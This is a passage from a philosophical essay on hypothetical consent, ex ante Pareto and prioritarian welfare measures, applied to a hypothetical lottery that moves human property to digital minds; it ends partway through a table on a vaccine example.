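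Even the named-losers version would get everyone's support if we imagine asking people before they knew whose names were on the list, because each person's prospects would then be the same as in the lottery. The economist John Harsanyi argued for utilitarianism from an imagined choice of this kind, in which nobody knows who they will turn out to be. An organiser who is free to pick when the imagined choice takes place can claim hypothetical consent to any scheme that raises average welfare. He could go back further and imagine people who don't yet know whether they will be humans or digital minds, and they might agree to give the digital minds everything.

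Posner's defenders could say that we should ask what people would accept while they face the risk together, because after the draw each answer only reflects who won. This is sensible, and it is why the poker player should abandon the hand. But it is a claim about which moment is fair, so it needs an argument about fairness, which an appeal to consent can't provide. Nor is it always fair to hold people to what they would have accepted when they knew less, because then the owner of the painting would have to sell.

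### Enoch's unconscious patients

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, thinks hypothetical consent does matter in some cases. An unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for this, but she can't give it. It seems natural to say they may go ahead because she would have agreed if she had been conscious.

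Enoch considers two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is Dworkin's, that consent has force only if someone actually gives it, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help you if you are thirsty. The second is that hypothetical consent is redundant even where it seems relevant. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would agree to it, and she would agree because she wants to go on living. Then it seems to be permissible because she wants to go on living, and we can leave her hypothetical consent out of the explanation.

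Enoch accepts that the permission to treat the patient ultimately rests on her reasons, but he denies that this makes her hypothetical consent irrelevant. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, but if any of them would have had the same effect in an organism, knowing that the substance is soluble may be enough to explain that effect. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, blindly obeys doctors, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, and may not treat her otherwise, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

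Enoch thinks this reply may work for conditions such as "if she had been conscious" or "if he had been well informed". It may not work for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to is perhaps already asking what reasons there are. The organiser's claim seems closer to this last kind. He knows only the 1,000 humans' odds, and since those odds are good, he infers that they would agree. Unless he finds out something about the people themselves, their hypothetical consent adds nothing to the welfare figures he already has.

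Enoch uses two other patients to show why that matters. One is a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments forbid a transfusion, and the other is terrified of needles. Both are unconscious, and neither would agree to a transfusion if conscious. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who is afraid of needles. He thinks treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic, even if surviving would be just as good for her, but he isn't sure it would be wrong.

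Enoch thinks the two cases differ because the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, while the patient who fears the needle may regard his fear as something that merely happens to him. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse the blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it, whereas the other patient may wish he didn't want to avoid the needle. Giving her the transfusion is therefore a kind of assault on her self in a way that giving it to him is not. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, since we can suppose that both patients would give up their objections if they were rational. Nor does how they would feel afterwards, because a Christian Scientist might be glad to be alive even though her faith forbade the treatment.

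Someone could object that only her deep commitments now matter, and not her hypothetical refusal. To separate the two, Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is just as devout but weak-willed, and who would have asked for the transfusion if he had been awake and facing death. His commitments count against the treatment, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch finds this case unclear. He suspects that it differs both from the case of a believer who would have refused and from that of a patient with no religious objection, which would mean that commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. He adds that he doesn't much mind which account is right, since they are so close.

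### Whose decision it is

The Christian Scientist's case involves what Enoch calls nonalienation. People want to live by their deeper commitments and don't want others to force them to live against them. People also want certain decisions to be theirs, which Enoch calls sovereignty. His example is a daughter who worries about her father's health and won't pass him the salt at dinner, even after he says he understands the risk and wants it anyway. None of the father's deep commitments concerns salt, so she isn't alienating him from anything. But she should accept his decision, because it is his body and his dinner.

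Actual consent can matter for sovereignty or for nonalienation, but hypothetical consent can only serve nonalienation, and only sometimes. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient as she would deeply want respect her commitments, but they can't respect a decision she never made. This is why, when someone refuses sex, it doesn't matter that she would have agreed under other conditions. Enoch suggests that contracts, too, are mostly about sovereignty, and that this may be why Dworkin's remark about hypothetical contracts is so convincing.

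Enoch thinks that political authority is also largely a matter of sovereignty. A dictator whose rule suited everyone's deepest commitments would have that in his favour, but he would still be a dictator. Enoch concludes that theories which base legitimate authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use hypothetical consent to justify moving a whole society's property, because such a scheme is an exercise of political authority, whatever it does to people's expected welfare.

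His account rests heavily on intuitions about particular patients, and he says he hasn't ruled out every other explanation of them. The cases also favour hypothetical consent in a way that the standard scheme doesn't, because the doctor acts for the patient's good and the patient survives if the treatment works. In the standard scheme the losers' holdings go to digital minds, and someone who would have agreed to it may end up with nothing.

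### Would each of the thousand agree?

If the figures follow Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's definition of welfare, each of the 1,000 would agree as far as her own interests go. Suppose the organiser could have asked everyone but didn't bother, and the hundred losers include a woman who would gladly have signed. He can tell her that the scheme didn't go against anything she deeply cared about. But he can't use the excuse that doctors have with an unconscious patient, because she was awake and could have answered him.

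Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that fits the woman's complaint. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked him, but he would resent your borrowing it without asking. The woman can likewise say that she would have agreed to stake everything she owned, but resents not being asked. The 900 winners can make the same complaint, since the organiser entered them in the lottery without asking too, though they have less reason to complain.

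Another woman who lost the gamble lived in the house her grandparents built. She regards it as her family's and would never have staked it, though she knows the gamble was good for her. If the figures count only self-interest, her refusal doesn't lower her expected welfare, so the scheme still satisfies ex ante Pareto. Like the first woman, she has a complaint about sovereignty, but she also has one about nonalienation. The organiser might remind her that her expected welfare was 10.8, but she could accept that and still object, just as the Christian Scientist could accept a doctor's claim that the blood would do her good and still refuse it.

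Attachments of this kind may be common. People care about their homes, their work and whether humans govern themselves, and some of these commitments have little to do with how well their own lives go. Others might change their minds for a larger prize. The woman with the family house might have given in to temptation if the organiser had offered 20 instead of 12. She would then resemble the weak-willed Christian Scientist, and it isn't obvious that the organiser could rely on the answer she would have given.

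People who would refuse because they are afraid of risk are harder to classify. Suppose a man panics at any gamble and wishes he didn't. If he would accept the scheme after thinking calmly, his panic doesn't count on Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's scale, and 10.8 is the right figure for him. On Enoch's account, his panic is like the fear of needles, so his hypothetical refusal would carry little weight if nobody could ask him. But if he is conscious and actually says no, overriding him still offends against his sovereignty.

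A widow with three small children may be cautious for reasons she fully endorses. The same scale allows for caution like hers, so the scheme may be a bad deal for her even in advance, in which case the organiser can't claim she would have agreed. Her caution may look much like the other man's panic from outside, and an organiser who wants the scheme to go ahead has a motive to call both panic. Enoch himself warns that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

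The table applies Enoch's distinction to people who lose everything in the lottery.

| The loser | Was the decision hers? | Did the scheme fit her deeper commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the odds and signed gladly | Yes | Yes |
| Signed for the money, against her convictions | Yes | No |
| Nobody asked, but she would have agreed | No | Yes |
| Nobody asked, and she would have refused because of the family house | No | No |
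| Refused out of a fear that she disowns, and the organiser entered her anyway | No | Mostly |
| Was unconscious, but would have agreed | Nobody could ask her | Yes |
| Was unconscious, and would have refused because of the family house | Nobody could ask her | No |

People may also refuse because they have misunderstood. Enoch describes a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unstable. You don't share a language and an interpreter will take time to arrive, so you hold him back against his will. Perhaps this is permissible, since he would have changed his plans if he had known. A woman who refuses the standard scheme because she thinks her chance of ruin is one in two is like him in some ways. But you hold the man back only until the interpreter can explain, and then he can decide for himself. The organiser can explain the odds and ask her again. If he enters her in the lottery without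 explaining them and she loses, learning that the odds were better than she thought won't get her stake back.

### Selling real tickets

When losses are separate, the organiser can avoid most of these problems by asking people and entering only those who accept. If 600 people sign and he draws one in ten of them, 60 lose everything, and the 400 who refused stay at 10. Those 60 actually agreed to the risk, as people who buy lottery tickets do, so Posner's comparison fits them.

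Their consent may still not settle everything, because actual consent can reduce a wrong without removing it. In Enoch's boxing example, someone might think the whole sport wrong and still think a punch is less wrong because the other boxer agreed to fight. Someone who signed with full information has little to complain about when the organiser collects her stake. If he then leaves her to starve while the 540 winners and the digital minds prosper, she has a stronger complaint, because she never gave up her claim to help.

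Hypothetical consent is a poor reason for not asking people who could have been asked. Negotiating with millions of people is expensive, so Posner imagines the bargain they would make if negotiating cost nothing. But that cost matters less when so much is at stake. Although nobody interviews every driver before choosing a liability rule, it would be strange to cite the price of a survey as the reason for risking everything that people own.

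Asking each person works less well when everyone shares the same loss. If a single draw decides whether digital minds take all human property, someone who refuses can't stay at 10 while everyone else gambles, because she loses with the rest. The agreement of 999 other people doesn't amount to her consent. The organiser could require unanimity, but then one person could block a scheme that everybody else wants. He could instead hold a vote, which would give her a say, but she would still be bound by a gamble she had rejected.

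Some of the 1,000 will be infants, who can't sign anything and don't yet have commitments that the organiser could consult. A parent might sign for them, but would have to decide based on what is good for the child. If the child lost everything, the organiser could at most tell her that the gamble was in her interest.

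## Two medicines for two children, and the case against judging by expected welfare

If an organiser can't appeal to consent, his only defence is ex ante Pareto, the principle that favours whatever raises everyone's expected welfare.

### Why the principle is hard to give up

Suppose the organiser calls off the scheme because it would ruin a hundred people. He has to tell each of the 1,000 that he turned down an offer worth 10.8 to her and left her with 10. He can't say he was protecting the losers from the winners, because nobody was a loser or a winner yet. If he says he did it for those who would have lost, each of the 1,000 can reply that she had already allowed for her chance of losing.

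Expected utility theory gives each possible outcome a value and ranks risky policies by their average value, weighted by probability. As Fleurbaey (2009) explains in *Assessing risky social situations*, Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who ranks a society's policies this way and also accepts ex ante Pareto must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the weights are equal, this ranking is utilitarian.

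Ann and Bob can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Each expects 2 either way, so the two options are equally good if we judge by expected welfare. Under expected utility theory, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, "Ann 4, Bob 0" and "Ann 0, Bob 4". If we are impartial, those outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as both having 2. The same reasoning works for other numbers, so it leaves no room for a preference for equality.

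Anyone who is impartial and accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore approve the standard scheme even when everyone knows who will lose, because it raises total human welfare. If we think it wrong to ruin a hundred known people so that 900 others can gain a little, we have to reject one of the premises.

Harsanyi's other argument, which imagines people choosing without knowing who they will turn out to be, also leads to utilitarianism. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thinks this argument assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, since utilitarianism is roughly self-interested rationality plus impartiality. If I put a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are better off, I can't justify it by saying that you would have accepted this had you been equally likely to be any of us. Parfit makes the same complaint about judging by expected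 benefits, which counts only self-interested reasons and so ignores any reason we might have to favour people because they are badly off.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the other premise in 1967. Suppose we can either give Ann a prize worth 4 or toss a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it. If it is equally good for either of them to have the prize, expected utility theory implies that the toss is no better than giving it to Ann. Yet the toss seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. One view that sides with Diamond, ex ante egalitarianism, keeps ex ante Pareto and applies our concern for equality to people's expected welfare instead of their outcomes. It can approve the lottery that ruins a hundred people while condemning the scheme that ruins a hundred people on a list.

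Fleurbaey objects that someone who holds this view can approve a policy they are certain to regret. He imagines that climate change will follow one of two scenarios. In one, people at high latitudes gain and people near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either would leave welfare distributed much worse than if the climate hadn't changed. But since everyone might gain or lose, nobody's expected welfare need fall, so an ex ante egalitarian would have to call the change harmless beforehand and catastrophic afterwards, whichever scenario came true.

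Diamond's example may not require us to give up expected utility theory either. The philosopher John Broome suggested that losing after a fair toss is a different and better outcome for Bob than losing without having had a chance. If we count that difference, the toss ranks higher. Fleurbaey leaves it to later research to build this difference into his own formula, and Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) take up that problem in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

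### Adam, Bill and the informed guardians

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve turn the complaint about certain regret into an argument against ex ante Pareto. Adam and Bill are ten years old and will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can make one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. The equal medicine would leave both boys considerably impaired, able to make out shapes at a moderate distance but not to recognise a friend across the street. The gamble would leave one boy with excellent sight and the other severely impaired, able to make out shapes only when they are close. Each boy is equally likely to get the better outcome. On a scale where full sight is 1, the considerable impairment is 0.8 and the severe one 0.65.

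| Medicine | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gamble | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The gamble gives both boys better prospects, so ex ante Pareto implies that Teresa should choose it. She could explain to whichever boy did badly that she had weighed his chances as would a guardian who had the same information and considered only his interests.

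Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian who knows only what Teresa knows is not the best guardian a child could have. They argue that if Teresa could have found out without effort or loss which boy would be lucky, but hadn't, she could hardly defend the gamble to Bill afterwards by saying that she and his guardian had both thought it was in his interest. She should care about what is good for the boys, so whenever she can, she should go by what fully informed guardians would tell her.

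In the actual case, nobody can find out which boy the gamble would leave worse off. But Teresa can work out what the guardians would say if they knew. One would want the gamble, and the other would want the equal medicine because the gamble would leave his boy at 0.65. She would side with the second guardian, whichever boy was his, since she thinks helping the boy who would be worse off matters more than giving the other boy perfect sight. She already knows what she would choose with full information, so she should choose it now.

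The general rule, the Principle of Full Information, is that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way whichever state of the world turned out to be the true one, you should rank them that way now. This seems very hard to deny. It implies that 0.8 for each boy should be ranked above an expected 0.825, so anyone who accepts it in this case has to reject ex ante Pareto.

A utilitarian can accept the principle and still choose the gamble. The boys' total welfare is 1.65 with the gamble and 1.6 with the equal medicine, whoever is lucky, so full information would never change her mind. The argument only works against people who would refuse to give Adam perfect sight at Bill's expense if they knew Adam would be the lucky one. They have to give up either that view or ex ante Pareto. Harsanyi's argument leads to the same choice, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's relies on a weaker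 assumption, since it doesn't require Teresa to follow expected utility theory in general.

The same reasoning applies to the standard scheme with separate losses. Whichever hundred names the organiser draws, he will ruin those people so that 900 others can rise from 10 to 12. If he would refuse to do this knowing their names, he should refuse to hold the draw.

This depends on there being exactly a hundred losers. If each person drew separately, the number would vary, and the organiser might think the result worth it if few enough people lost. If he gives priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, he would approve if at most 87 people lost, which has roughly a 9 percent chance of happening. He can then no longer be sure what he would choose with full information, so the principle doesn't apply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend it to cases where an informed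 person would sometimes be indifferent, but that doesn't cover this case, because he would sometimes prefer the scheme. It would be strange to forbid a lottery with exactly a hundred losers but not one with about a hundred, so a complete theory needs some way of weighing the states against each other.

They acknowledge that the principle also gives no guidance when only one person's welfare is at stake. If Adam were the only patient, informed guardians would recommend the gamble if he was going to be lucky and the other medicine if he wasn't, but Teresa couldn't know which they would recommend. The same is true when everyone gains or loses together. In the common loss version of the scheme, all 1,000 informed guardians would want it in the 90 percent case and all would oppose it in the 10 percent case. They do not object to ex ante Pareto in these situations.

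They also ask whether it matters that the unlucky boy had a fair chance. On one view, lotteries are fair only because they prevent favouritism, so if everybody knows that Teresa is impartial, tossing a coin between the boys is no better than picking one. On another view, an equal chance is a share of something valuable, and having had it makes ending up worse off less unfair, even though it adds nothing to the loser's welfare once he has lost. Teresa then has to compare two boys at 0.8 with one boy at 1 and another at 0.65 who had an even chance of perfect sight, and she might prefer the second outcome. In the standard scheme the losers fall to 0, so a fair draw would have much more to make up for.

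### What Teresa could say to Bill

Johann Frick replied to them in 2013 in *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person*. As an ex ante contractualist, he thinks Teresa owes Adam and Bill separate justifications, each based on that boy's own chances. A defender of this view can say that Teresa doesn't know of either boy in particular that the gamble is bad for him. She knows that one of them will end up at 0.65, but this gives neither boy a complaint, because each boy's complaint has to rest on his own chances. If she learned that it would be Bill, going ahead would mean sacrificing him for Adam. That would be a different choice, so what she would do with that knowledge doesn't tell her what to do without it.

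The dispute is about whether learning the unlucky boy's name teaches Teresa anything morally important. She already knows that one boy will end up at 1 and the other at 0.65, so the name tells her nothing important if morality depends on how people end up. But the name matters a great deal if morality depends on what she can say to each boy.

But the ex ante view has an awkward consequence. Suppose Teresa can open an envelope to learn which boy the gamble would sacrifice. If she opens it, she will have to choose the equal medicine, which gives each boy 0.8. If she leaves it shut, she may choose the gamble, which is worth 0.825 to each. Both guardians would want her to leave it shut. It is odd for a moral theory to imply that she should stay ignorant of who will be hurt so that she may hurt him. A supporter of ex ante Pareto will reply that opening the envelope makes both boys' prospects worse,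 and will ask what is gained by it.

Another reply is that if Adam and Bill were adults and both wanted the gamble, Teresa should respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt this, because the two men's preferences would rest on poor information, and because autonomy only requires us to defer to people about choices they have a right to make. Teresa owns the medicines, so giving the men the one with equal outcomes doesn't take any decision away from them.

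The second answer isn't available against the standard scheme, because people there stake what they already own, as when a woman bets her own house. The first answer remains, but on its own it would also count against starting a business or accepting an operation. People do these things without knowing how they will go, and we usually respect their choices. So the argument from full information is a stronger objection to an organiser who enters people in a lottery on his own authority than to one who runs a lottery for people who signed up.

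It also matters whom the decision-maker works for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that if Adam and Bill had each hired Teresa to look after his expected interests, she might have good reason to choose the gamble. This complicates their opening example of advice on mammograms. The officials and the doctors who follow their advice are partly agents of the women, and it would be wrong to urge a woman to have a test that is expected to harm her. The officials could also only give advice, and each woman could still decide for herself.

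But the officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly. The authors imagine a policy that takes money from services that benefit every woman modestly and spends it on training or equipment that reduces false alarms, until screening no longer lowers the expected welfare of the women who have it. Doctors could then recommend it in good conscience. Every woman's expected welfare might still be slightly lower than without the policy, but fewer women would die early. The authors think the officials would have reason to choose this policy, though they describe their conclusions about real cases as more speculative. A government that considered moving its citizens' property to digital minds would have both duties.

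### One person's risk and a risk spread over several people

The principle doesn't cover cases with one patient, which might be a mere gap or might reflect a moral difference. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) argues that the difference is real. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012), which disagrees, describes their main example. A woman has an even chance of developing a slight impairment, which would limit how far she can walk, or a very severe one, which would leave her in bed for most of the day. She has to take one of two treatments before she knows which impairment she will develop. One would cure the slight impairment. The other would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up but would still need help to move about. Considering only her own interests, she is indifferent between them.

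Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing on her behalf could reasonably be indifferent too, as long as we set aside how well off other people are. Now suppose that half of a group of people will develop the slight impairment and half the very severe one, and that each person has the same preferences as the woman. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should give everyone in this group the treatment for the very severe impairment, and they cite a survey in which other people agreed.

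Otsuka and Voorhoeve use this pair of cases against the priority view, the form of prioritarianism that Parfit made famous. It gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. If it is better to help the half of the group who would be bedridden, the same weights make it better to help the woman in the possible future where she is bedridden, even though she doesn't mind which treatment she gets. A strong enough priority view would give her that treatment even if she slightly preferred the other one. They object that this treats one woman's possible futures as if they belonged to different people.

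They explain the difference by what we can say to the person who does badly. They describe a parent who has to move either to the city, which would be better for a disabled child, or to the suburbs, which would be better for an able-bodied child by a larger margin. If she has one child, who might turn out disabled or able-bodied, she can move to the suburbs and, if he turns out disabled, tell him that she was looking after his own interests in case he turned out able-bodied. If she has two children, one of each kind, she can't say this to the disabled child, because she moved for his brother's sake.

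If they are right, the two versions of the standard scheme do differ. When losses are separate, the hundred people who lose everything can point to 900 who gained from the same policy. When the loss is common, no human gains at another's expense, and the organiser can tell each of the 1,000 that she faced the risk in exchange for her own chance of reaching 12.

Porter doesn't share the intuition about the single patient. He thinks it natural to spare her the risk of a life in bed, even if she is indifferent, and notes that the survey was about the group. He also rejects the charge that the priority view ignores the separateness of persons, the standard complaint against utilitarianism. Unlike a utilitarian, a prioritarian won't make a very badly off person give up one unit of welfare to save a very well off person from losing two. If anything, the complaint has to be that the view ignores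 the unity of a single life.

Even then, he argues, we don't have to accept a justification just because it is available. Suppose Emma has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. We could offer her a coin toss between fifteen years and immediate release, and if she got fifteen years we could tell her that the toss had been for her sake. Someone who believes in deserved punishment would not be persuaded. In the same way, someone who thinks that justice is about protecting people from terrible outcomes can hold that the patient's prospects don't determine what justice requires. The comparison is imperfect, because the reason for giving Emma ten years has little to do with what is good for her, while the treatment is meant to help the patient. Porter answers that on some theories, such as Hegel's, punishment does honour the criminal, and that people who hold these theories still wouldn't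 toss the coin.

Parfit replies more directly with a case about Tom and Ted, two strangers whom we can't consult. We could raise a badly off man from 10 to 20 or a well-off man from 80 to 91, but we have to choose one kind of help before we know which situation the men are in. In one version, one man is badly off and the other is well off, and we don't know which is which. In another, they are either both badly off or both well off. In a third, our choice affects only Tom.

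In every version, helping in the well-off case gives Tom a slightly higher expected benefit, 5.5 against 5. If we choose it and he turns out to be at 10, he can complain that we should have helped people who are badly off. We can reply that his expected benefit was higher this way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think his complaint is still good in the first version, where Ted is the one who benefited. Parfit asks why our reply should satisfy Tom when Ted is in the same position as he is, or isn't there at all, since Tom's own prospects are the same. Otsuka and Voorhoeve could say that in the first version Tom has a rival with a weaker claim, but this doesn't explain why having no rival should weaken Tom's own claim.

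He also offers prioritarians a way to agree that the cases differ. Suppose Jack will live to 70 unless we take a gamble that gives him an even chance of living to 90 or to 60. The gamble raises his life expectancy to 75. Now suppose Jack and Jill will both live to 70 unless we take a gamble that gives Jill an even chance of living to 90 and Jack an even chance of living only to 60. Her life expectancy rises to 80 and his drops to 65. If we give priority to people whose prospects are worse, as well as to people who end up worse off, we have more reason to refuse the second gamble. This makes the priority view harder to refute, but it also makes expected welfare matter in its own right.

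Parfit's most useful distinction here may be between people the organiser can ask and people the organiser can't. Parfit thinks we should be more cautious when choosing for an unconscious person than she could reasonably be when choosing for herself. If she is awake and prefers the gamble, we may have to respect that, even if the other treatment would make the outcome better in expectation. On this view, an organiser who uses priority weights would keep infants out of the standard scheme but might still let in adults who asked to join.

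The wider argument over equality and priority continues. Otsuka has since found a case that the priority view, unlike egalitarianism, seems able to handle, and O’Brien (2026) examines it in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*.

### Four ways to score the standard scheme

These views imply different verdicts on the standard scheme. To compare them, we use the square root as the priority weight throughout. Utilitarians add up expected welfare. Ex ante egalitarians can take the square root of each person's expected welfare and add these up. On the ordinary priority view, we take the square root of what each person ends up with, add these up, and then average over the possible outcomes. The last row of the table gives Fleurbaey's own formula.

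| Way of scoring | No scheme | Named losers | Separate losses | Common loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected welfare | 10,000 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Square roots of expected welfare | 3,162.3 | 3,117.7 | 3,286.3 | 3,286.3 |
| Expected square roots of final welfare | 3,162.3 | 3,117.7 | 3,117.7 | 3,117.7 |
| Fleurbaey's formula | 10 | 9.72 | 9.72 | 10.8 |

The priority view in the third row rejects every version. With separate losses, the total is 900 × √12 + 100 × √0 = 3,117.7, less than the current 1,000 × √10 = 3,162.3. With a common loss, it is 90 percent of 1,000 × √12, which is also 3,117.7. The cautious woman who weighed her own welfare by its square root did the same calculation, but hers reflected her own dislike of the gamble. On Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's scale, the welfare figures already allow for her fear of ruin, so the priority view adds further caution on top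 of her own.

Fleurbaey thinks this is hard to defend when everyone shares the same fate. Nobody ends up worse off than anyone else, whatever happens, so a concern about inequality gives no reason to overrule what all 1,000 people want for themselves. To him it looks like plain paternalism. A prioritarian who follows Parfit will answer that their concern is with the 1,000 people who will be at 0 in the bad case, not with inequality.

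Fleurbaey's formula uses the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everybody had it, which economists call the equally distributed equivalent. With separate losses, the average square root of people's welfare is 0.9 × 3.464 = 3.118, and squaring that gives an equivalent of 9.72. This is less than 10, so under the formula the risk should be refused. With a common loss, the equivalent is 12 if things go well and 0 if they don't. Its average is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the risk should be accepted.

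He shows that fairly modest requirements lead to this formula. The first is dominance, which is close to the Principle of Full Information and requires that an option at least as good in every possible state be at least as good overall. The second is that if in each state everyone has the same welfare, we should follow their expected welfare. The third is that making everybody better off for certain counts as an improvement. For any risky policy, we can replace the actual distribution in each state with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, this makes the policy neither better nor worse. Everybody now faces the same gamble, so we can rank it by its expected value.

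The formula gives a consistent position to people who dislike both the hundred victims and the paternalism. But its verdict on the common loss is more secure than its refusal of separate losses, because the figure of 10.8 for the common loss stays the same however much priority we give to the worse off, while the refusal depends on that weight. With the square root, the formula would approve separate losses if the prize were a little over 12.35, or if the chance of ruin were below about 8.7 percent. With the logarithm, it would refuse them however large the prize, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and a single ruined person would outweigh any gain.

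Some people will feel that a loss that strikes everybody is worse than scattered losses, and that the formula ranks the two in the wrong order. Fleurbaey suspects that they are thinking of later generations, whose existence a general catastrophe might threaten. His calculation is supposed to cover everyone whose interests are at stake, including future people, so on his view we should count them in the sum rather than add a special penalty for catastrophe. The standard scheme includes only 1,000 people alive now. If a shared catastrophe also meant a bad life for all their descendants, 10.8 would be the wrong number. He also warns that avoiding catastrophes for their own sake means concentrating risk on a few people, as the lottery does.

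### What happens when digital minds are in the count

The common loss gets 10.8 because all the humans end up equally well off. But the scheme also involves digital minds, whose welfare doesn't fall when the humans are ruined. Parfit makes a similar point about Tom and Ted. If most other people are at 50, an egalitarian has a reason to help Tom when he is at 10, even if the choice affects nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve avoid such comparisons by considering one person's fate in isolation, but an organiser who has to decide about real digital minds can't do that.

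Fleurbaey's formula is unusually sensitive to people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or a coin toss between 4 and 0. If she is the only person, the formula rates the two equally. Now add Bob, who has 2 whatever happens. With the square root, the certain option scores 2, while the toss scores about 2.91 if Ann wins and 0.5 if she loses, for an average of 1.71. Adding Bob therefore makes the toss worse than the certain option.

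Digital minds can affect the common loss in the same way. In the table below, the first three groups of digital minds are bystanders. In the last row, each ruined human's holdings go to one digital mind, which gets as much welfare from them as the human did.

| Who is in the count | No scheme | Common loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 10 | 10.8 | Accept |
| 1,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds at 10 | 10 | 10.13 | Accept |
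| 1,000 humans and 10,000 digital minds at 10 | 10 | 9.98 | Refuse |
| 1,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds at 100 | 43.31 | 43.29 | Refuse |
| 1,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds at 100, which rise to 110 if the humans are ruined | 43.31 | 43.54 | Accept |

If the digital minds are no better off than the humans, the verdict changes from acceptance to refusal once there are about 2,840 of them. The 1,000 ruined humans are then a minority that has fallen far behind the others, whose lives go on as before, much like the hundred losers of the lottery. As the number of unaffected digital minds grows, the formula approaches the ordinary priority view, which refuses the common loss anyway. Copying could produce millions of digital minds, and at that scale Fleurbaey's reason for treating a common loss differently practically disappears.

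Fleurbaey proves that anyone who cares about equality and accepts dominance cannot always ignore bystanders, the people whose welfare a choice doesn't change. Let option A give Ann and Bob 2 each. Option B leaves Bob at 2 and flips a coin for Ann, who gets 4.01 on heads and 0.01 on tails. Option C uses the same coin and gives each of them 2.99 on heads and 0.99 on tails. If we can ignore Bob when his welfare doesn't change, B is better than A, because Ann expects 2.01. A is better than C, because under C each expects only 1.99. So B should be better than C. But however the coin lands, B is much less equal than C and its total is only 0.03 higher, so anyone with an ordinary preference for equality prefers C's outcome. By dominance, C is then better than B. To escape the contradiction while keeping dominance, we have to go back to a weighted sum of utilities.

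This troubles him most in the case of the dead, who are the only people sure to face no risk. It seems absurd that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should affect which risks we may take. We could leave past people out, but then our assessment of the same policy would change as more people died. The absurdity of counting the dead gives us no reason to leave out digital minds that exist when the scheme begins, if they have welfare at all.

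In the last row of the table, the digital minds also gain, and the scheme becomes acceptable again. A rise from 100 to about 100.9 for each of them when the humans are ruined would be enough. Counting their gains also changes the result for the lottery. If the holdings of the hundred losers raised each of the 1,000 digital minds from 100 to 101, separate losses would score 43.35 against 43.31, and so would the version with a list of names. The ordinary priority view would also approve all of these schemes. The square root gives priority to the worse off, but gains to beings ten times as well off as a human can still outweigh her loss if enough of them gain.

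The Principle of Full Information doesn't settle the common loss even when digital minds are involved. An informed organiser would want the scheme if humans were going to win, whatever he thought of the other case, so there is still no single answer he would give in every state. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve's defence of gambling with one person's prospects becomes weaker. The parent with one child could say that nobody else had profited from the child's bad luck, but the ruined humans can see that the digital minds have their property. The humans' chance of reaching 12 was for their own sake, but it doesn't follow that the digital minds had to receive everything the humans lost.

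Under this formula, the scheme is better if digital minds give some resources back to humans in the bad outcome. In the last row of the table, that outcome leaves humans at 0 and digital minds at 110, which is as good as everyone having 27.5. If each digital mind returned one unit, humans would be at 1 and digital minds at 109, which is as good as everyone having 32.7. The scheme's overall score would rise from 43.54 to 44.06. If digital minds used resources 1,000 times as efficiently, returning a whole unit would reduce their welfare too much. The best amount to return would be far smaller, just as the human share shrank in Hong's square-root formula, but it would never be zero.

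## Mass vaccination, and choosing by lot whom to sacrifice

Fleurbaey's formula depends only on how well off people end up, so a lottery whose losers go bankrupt through bad luck gets the same score as one in which officials take the losers' houses. Johann Frick believes that a difference like this can make a policy impermissible. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends judging a risky policy by each person's chances, but Frick applies that standard to every act the policy involves. A policy that starts out good for everyone may therefore become impermissible once somebody has to harm a known person.

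### Three vaccines

In Frick's main example, which Rüger and Suikkanen both describe, a virus will kill one million young children unless they get a vaccine. We can produce only one kind of vaccine and must give it to every child. This report added the names in the first column.

| Vaccine | Effect on each child | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed | One million children with a paralysed leg |
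| Risky | 99.9 percent chance of full health, 0.1 percent chance that the vaccine fails and the child dies | 1,000 deaths, nobody knows whose |
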